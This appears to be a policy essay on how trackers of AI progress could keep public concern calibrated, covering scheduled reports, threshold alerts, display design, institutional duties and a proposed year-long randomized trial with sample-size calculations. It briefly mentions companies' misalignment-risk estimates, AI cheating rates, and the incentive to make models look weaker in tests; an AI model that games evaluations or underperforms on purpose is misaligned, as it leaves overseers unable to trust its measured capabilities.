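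Dwarkesh Patel came to expect faster AI progress in the autumn of 2026, and a new data point on a familiar chart doesn't seem to have been the main reason. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

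One important influence was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Patel writes that in 2024 models could barely solve any problems from a high school competition, and that in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the subject, in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research resembles the mathematics AI is good at, because it rewards persistence and combining known ideas, and researchers can test whether a new method works. The essay also cites METR, which spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, probably mostly because of AI.

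This is weak evidence of dishabituation, because there is little sign that Patel's response had weakened beforehand. Patel had argued for a year and a half that models' limited ability to learn on the job held back their usefulness. That was a reason to doubt that rapid progress would continue to matter, and new evidence could have changed Patel's mind even if Patel had never stopped paying attention.

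One example also can't show which evidence changed Patel's view, because the mathematical results, the figures from AI companies and months of debate all arrived at around the same time. It can't show how a typical reader would respond either, since few people study AI for a living. Tom Davidson, another close observer, writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that he became more confident that AI would soon automate AI research after reading METR's report on Anthropic. But people who read the same evidence and didn't change their minds are much less likely to write an essay about it, so public changes of mind are a biased sample of how readers respond.

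Informed people also still disagreed widely after these results. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion Patel published two weeks after the essay, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Both follow AI closely, so they probably disagree more because they interpret the evidence differently than because one of them has stopped noticing it.

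## How could an AI tracker keep its readers' concern calibrated, and how would we know?

The publisher of an AI tracker can choose when to release figures, what to show and what should happen when a figure gets high enough. Six such choices could plausibly help readers stay responsive. The evidence for them comes from the pandemic, security warnings and other subjects, because no one seems to have tested them on an AI tracker. Some AI companies and governments already use versions of them, mostly for other reasons.

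### Publishing on a fixed schedule

A tracker could publish on a set date each quarter and cover every model tested since the last release. Concordia AI, which monitors AI risks from China, reports this way. Its *10 key insights* summarises a report for the third quarter of 2025 that covers models from 15 developers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, promises a risk report every three to six months instead of with each new model.

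A schedule gives people a reason to look at a particular time, as the 4pm rush on the British COVID-19 dashboard showed, but there is little evidence that it makes them react more to what they see. The dashboard later moved to weekly updates, but the danger from the virus was falling at the same time, so we can't isolate the effect of the new schedule. The animal experiments on spacing don't give us reason to expect stronger reactions either.

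The better argument for publishing on a schedule is that a single result can be as uncertain as METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Readers who react to every such estimate are reacting partly to measurement error, whereas a quarterly release can pool several models and report the trend. A constant feed can also mix different kinds of news. For example, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry for one of Anthropic's risk reports (*Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report*, 2026), although a company's assessment of its risks is not itself an incident.

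The main drawback is that readers see old numbers. A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows 1.8-fold in three months ($2^{3/3.6}$) and 3.2-fold in six. Reports also take time to write. Concordia AI released its report for the first quarter of 2026 on 29 May, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

Deadlines can also make the tests worse. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late, then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. A periodic report can be too long for most people to read. Anthropic's August 2026 report ran to 186 pages, though Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was grateful for it and found almost all of it meaningfully new.

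### Sending an alert at a threshold

A tracker could instead send no alert until the time horizon of the best public model passes a threshold, such as 100 hours. The spacing of the thresholds determines how often alerts go out. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an alert at every tenfold increase would go out about once a year. An alert at every doubling would go out almost as often as a quarterly release.

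OpenAI issued something close to a threshold alert in August 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out this level for a forthcoming model, Astra, a conclusion the company had reached the night before. OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections, as *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

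The most relevant evidence on public responses comes from Southern California's smog alerts, which had lost most of their effect by the second day. That supports sending an alert only once, though people reading about AI may respond differently from families deciding whether to postpone a picnic.

A publisher also has to decide how sure to be before sending an alert. Suppose the threshold had been 24 hours when METR measured Opus 4.6. The best estimate was 12 hours, but the confidence interval reached 66 hours. A rule based on the best estimate would not have triggered an alert, while a rule that sends one whenever 24 hours can't be ruled out would have. The second rule gives earlier warning but also more false alarms. The tornado studies reached different conclusions about how much false alarms reduce people's response, so they offer little help in choosing between the two rules.

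Vague thresholds cause a different problem. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling in the rate of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research. After readers pointed out unclear wording, Anthropic explained in April 2026 that it meant as much progress in one year as would normally take two, not a doubling of researchers' productivity. If "effective" computing power normally grew ninefold a year, the threshold would be about 81-fold growth in a year.

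Even a clear threshold is useless if the tests can't show whether a model has crossed it. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Models had done so well on most of the relevant tests that the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urges Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. But quantitative thresholds also depend on adequate tests. METR's older tasks, for example, gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours, so they could not have supported a 24-hour alert.

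Publishers can also move a threshold as models approach it, sometimes for good reasons. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on updated thresholds near the beginning, which at least makes the changes easy to find.

Rare alerts leave readers unsure what silence means, as the American terrorism alert system did in its first four years. Anthropic's policy deals with this by combining alerts with scheduled reports. The company promises an extra analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has publicly analysed. A tracker could do the same, and use each scheduled release to confirm that no threshold has been crossed since the last one.

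### Changing the look only when the meaning changes

Under this rule, a tracker's colours and layout would stay the same through ordinary updates and change when a model crossed a threshold, growth sped up or slowed down, or the publisher changed its method.

In the app store experiment, students went on rejecting more risky apps when the warnings varied in appearance, but those warnings varied when nothing about the danger had changed. The experiment therefore supports changing a page's look often, not only when its meaning changes. Frequent changes would stop readers from using a new look as a signal. But a page that changes only when its meaning does will look identical for months, and readers may get used to it as students did to warnings that stayed the same.

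The best evidence for the rule is the security experiment in which most people did not immediately notice that a familiar message had changed. An AI tracker's readers could miss a change in the same way. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, 2026). The change removed one word from the label in a very long document, and most people who heard about it probably did so because journalists noticed it.

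When a tracker changes its method, its display should look different too, because readers can mistake a change of method for a change in the world. Georgia's count maps instead kept the same colours while the numbers behind them changed. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of its monitoring platform on 19 July 2026 and announced on 12 August that its risk indices had risen severalfold. The rise may be entirely real, but readers need to know how much of it would have appeared under the old method. One solution is to show figures from both methods side by side for a few releases.

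This rule would fail if the publisher were too reluctant to change the look, as with the terrorism level that stayed yellow for seven years. It would also fail if small fluctuations around a threshold turned the page red and back every few weeks. A publisher could prevent this by changing the look only after two consecutive releases on the new side of the threshold, though a real change would then take longer to appear.

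### Showing what AI can and can't do

A reader may not know what to make of a score of 150, but will understand that an AI system can now do a particular job it could not do last year. One aim of the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is to show what the most advanced systems can and can't currently do, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The report describes models advancing from apprentice-level to expert-level tasks in cyber security. It also reports that their success rate on software tasks that take a person about an hour rose from under 5% to over 40%.

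The experiments comparing lake-freeze records with temperature graphs support showing concrete states, but the evidence is only moderately direct because participants saw the graphs once. *Informing the Boiling Frog* also reports that people who saw the lake record thought the temperature had changed more, although they had not seen any temperatures. A tracker of concrete states could likewise make readers more concerned while making their estimates of the underlying number less accurate.

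Yes-or-no statements also depend on the threshold the publisher chooses. If a tracker counted a task as possible once models succeeded half the time, it would show "no" for the British figures on hour-long software tasks at both 5% and 40%, hiding at least an eightfold improvement. A rise from 49% to 51% would then look like a breakthrough. Printing the success rate beside the answer would fix this with little extra work.

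Once a tracker reports that AI can do a task, that answer will usually stay the same, and readers will stop learning anything from it. The publisher would have to keep adding harder tasks, and should include some that models still fail, such as METR's task of designing new AI evaluations. A list of only successes would lead readers to overestimate what AI can do.

### Adding a consequence and an action

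In its August notice, OpenAI explained what the Critical level meant and what it was doing about it, but gave ordinary readers nothing to do. A tracker could have told the people who run hospital networks to expect attackers to exploit new flaws sooner, and to install security updates within days instead of weeks. The business school IMD publishes an *AI Safety Clock*, which expresses the risk from uncontrolled AI as minutes to midnight. The latest reading comes with the phrase "a time for vigilance", which gives readers little idea what to do.

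Americans were indifferent to the terrorism colour scale, which suggests that warnings without instructions work badly. Sinclair and colleagues found that imagining a concrete scenario helped people learn from surprising figures. Neither finding shows that telling people what to do keeps them responsive over many updates, and the app store experiment suggests that it doesn't. Students in that experiment knew exactly what to do about each warning, but they heeded the unchanging ones less and less.

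A tracker can also suggest the wrong action. If it suggests something useless to make readers feel less helpless, they may notice and trust the number less. If it suggests supporting a particular bill, readers who oppose the bill may start to doubt the measurements. Demanding actions could tire readers, as distancing did. It seems best to advise people who have a specific job to do, and to tell everyone else when there is nothing useful for them to do yet.

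### Naming an institution that must respond

Public attention matters less if someone has a duty to act on the number. A tracker could state next to each threshold which body is responsible and what it must do. For example, a regulator might have to begin its own evaluation within 30 days of the threshold being crossed and publish the result.

Some institutions have part of what this would need. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The Commission may use these powers, which is weaker than being required to use them at a certain level. Martino Lena also points out that the office depends partly on the developers' own definitions of safety. *A Safety and Security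 Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have government agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each, based on the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories.

People with a defined job, such as hospital managers and first responders, found uses for numbers that the public could ignore. This supporting evidence comes from real institutions over long periods, so it is more relevant than an experiment lasting a few minutes. But it consists of anecdotes and official judgements, with no comparison group, and neither case involved a legal requirement to respond to an AI measurement.

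Institutions can also back out of commitments. Anthropic's policy names the people who approve each risk report, normally the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". But the company no longer promises to reduce its own risks to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors do. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to restore its commitments to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* considers honesty about such constraints better than promises the company won't keep, but warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also notes that the new reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

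A number that triggers a legal duty gives developers a reason to make their models look weaker in tests, so the testers should be independent of the developers. Some public attention is still necessary, because politicians are more likely to cut an institution's powers or budget when nobody is watching.

### Is this manipulation?

Someone could object that all this means choosing a presentation for its emotional effect. The lake graph is a good example, because its designers think it works by creating an illusion of sudden change. One of them, Rachit Dubey, told Grist, "We are not hoodwinking people." Both graphs represented the same amount of warming, which is a fair defence of the data. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because accurate data can still leave people with a false belief about how a change happened.

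A calibrated tracker has to lower concern when the evidence improves and state its rules in advance, which a publisher who only wants to frighten people would not accept. If a shorter doubling time turns the page amber, an equally large slowdown should turn it back, and the page should display that change just as prominently. The publisher should also announce a forecast before each release, such as a time horizon of 50 to 80 hours by March, and commit to describing anything below that range as slower progress than expected.

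Existing trackers only partly meet this standard. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used the Doomsday Clock since 1947 to express the danger of global catastrophe. According to ITWeb, the clock has moved back eight times and forward 18. It stood at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991 and 85 seconds in 2026. So it can lower concern, though the changes depend on judgement. IMD's clock began at 29 minutes, reached 20 in September 2025 (IMD, 2025) and 18 in March 2026 (IMD, 2026). Michael Wade, who directs the IMD centre behind it, says effective regulation could turn it back. But its readings combine a proprietary dashboard with expert opinion, so outsiders can't work out beforehand how many minutes a given amount of regulation would move it.

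Concordia AI's 2025 report shows how the choice of measure can hide good news. Its risk indices for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons rose and then fell for three model families: DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax. But its headline figures were based on the highest index so far, which cannot fall. A tracker of record capabilities has the same limitation. To reassure anyone, it would need to include measures that can show good news, such as safeguards, cheating rates or the pace of progress compared with the forecast.

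Rules stated in advance still aren't neutral, because someone has to decide that 100 hours deserves an alert and 50 does not, and that decision depends partly on how much risk people should accept. Publishing the rule lets readers see the decision and disagree with it before they know the results.

### A year-long trial

Researchers could test the first two design choices by randomly assigning people to receive the same tracker in one of three ways for a year:

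- constant updates, with a message whenever a new result comes in
- quarterly releases on dates announced in advance
- threshold alerts, with levels spaced so that about two alerts are likely during the year

If the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months and each alert threshold were three times the previous one, readers would get an alert about every 5.7 months. With wider spacing, the trial year could pass without an alert, and the trial would show only what happens when people receive none.

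The first outcome would be each reader's error in estimating the current value. Because the number grows exponentially, it makes sense to measure the error in doublings:

$$\text{error} = \left|\log_2\frac{\text{reader's estimate}}{\text{current value}}\right|$$

A reader who guesses 16 hours when the figure is 64 is off by two doublings. Researchers should survey readers on random dates. If they always asked the day before a quarterly release, the quarterly group would look badly informed because its last figure was three months old.

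The second outcome would be whether concern moves more with surprising results than with expected ones. At the end of the year, participants in all three groups would see the same set of perhaps ten genuine new results, some worrying and some reassuring. Before each one they would estimate the current value, forecast the new result and rate their concern from 0 to 100. Afterwards they would rate it again. Researchers could then split each result into two parts:

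$$\Delta C = a + b_E \underbrace{\log_2\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{previous estimate}}}_{\text{expected change}} + b_S \underbrace{\log_2\frac{\text{result}}{\text{forecast}}}_{\text{surprise}}$$

Here $\Delta C$ is the change in concern, and $a$ is its average when there is neither an expected change nor a surprise. The coefficients $b_E$ and $b_S$ are how much concern changes for each expected and each unexpected doubling, respectively. For measures where a lower number is worse, the signs are reversed. Suppose a reader thinks the time horizon is 32 hours, forecasts 40 and learns that it is 64. The reader expected 0.32 of that doubling, and the other 0.68 was a surprise.

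In a calibrated reader, $b_S$ should be clearly positive and larger than $b_E$, and concern should rise after worrying surprises and fall after reassuring ones. If constant updates cause habituation, $b_S$ should be smaller in the group that gets them, even if its members know the current value best. Saving the results for the end matters because showing everyone new figures every three months would give all three groups quarterly updates.

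### How many people it would need

For comparing the averages of two equal groups, the usual formula for the number of people in each is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. A difference of 0.2 is small: the average person in the higher group would score above about 58% of the lower group. For a 5% significance level, $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, $z_{1-\beta}$ is 0.84. The result is

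$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 390$$

Three groups therefore need nearly 1,200 people who finish the trial. But three groups allow three comparisons for each outcome, or six in all, and each adds a chance of a false positive. The table allows for this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. It also allows for 30% of participants dropping out.

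| Comparisons | People finishing, per group | People recruited, per group | Total recruited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 393 | 562 | 1,686 |
| 3 | 524 | 749 | 2,247 |
| 6 | 606 | 866 | 2,598 |

The second outcome may need more people than this, because ten results give only a rough measure of how responsive one person is. If half the variation in these scores were noise, a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations would appear as only 0.14, and the required number of people would double.

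People who get bored with constant updates may be the most likely to drop out of a trial, which would make their group look more responsive than it was. Recruiting more people would not fix this bias. Researchers should pay participants for answering the surveys whether or not they read the updates, and should analyze everyone as part of the group they were assigned to. Participants may also see METR's chart elsewhere, which would make the groups more alike. Using a less famous measure would reduce that problem, though people might care less about it from the start.
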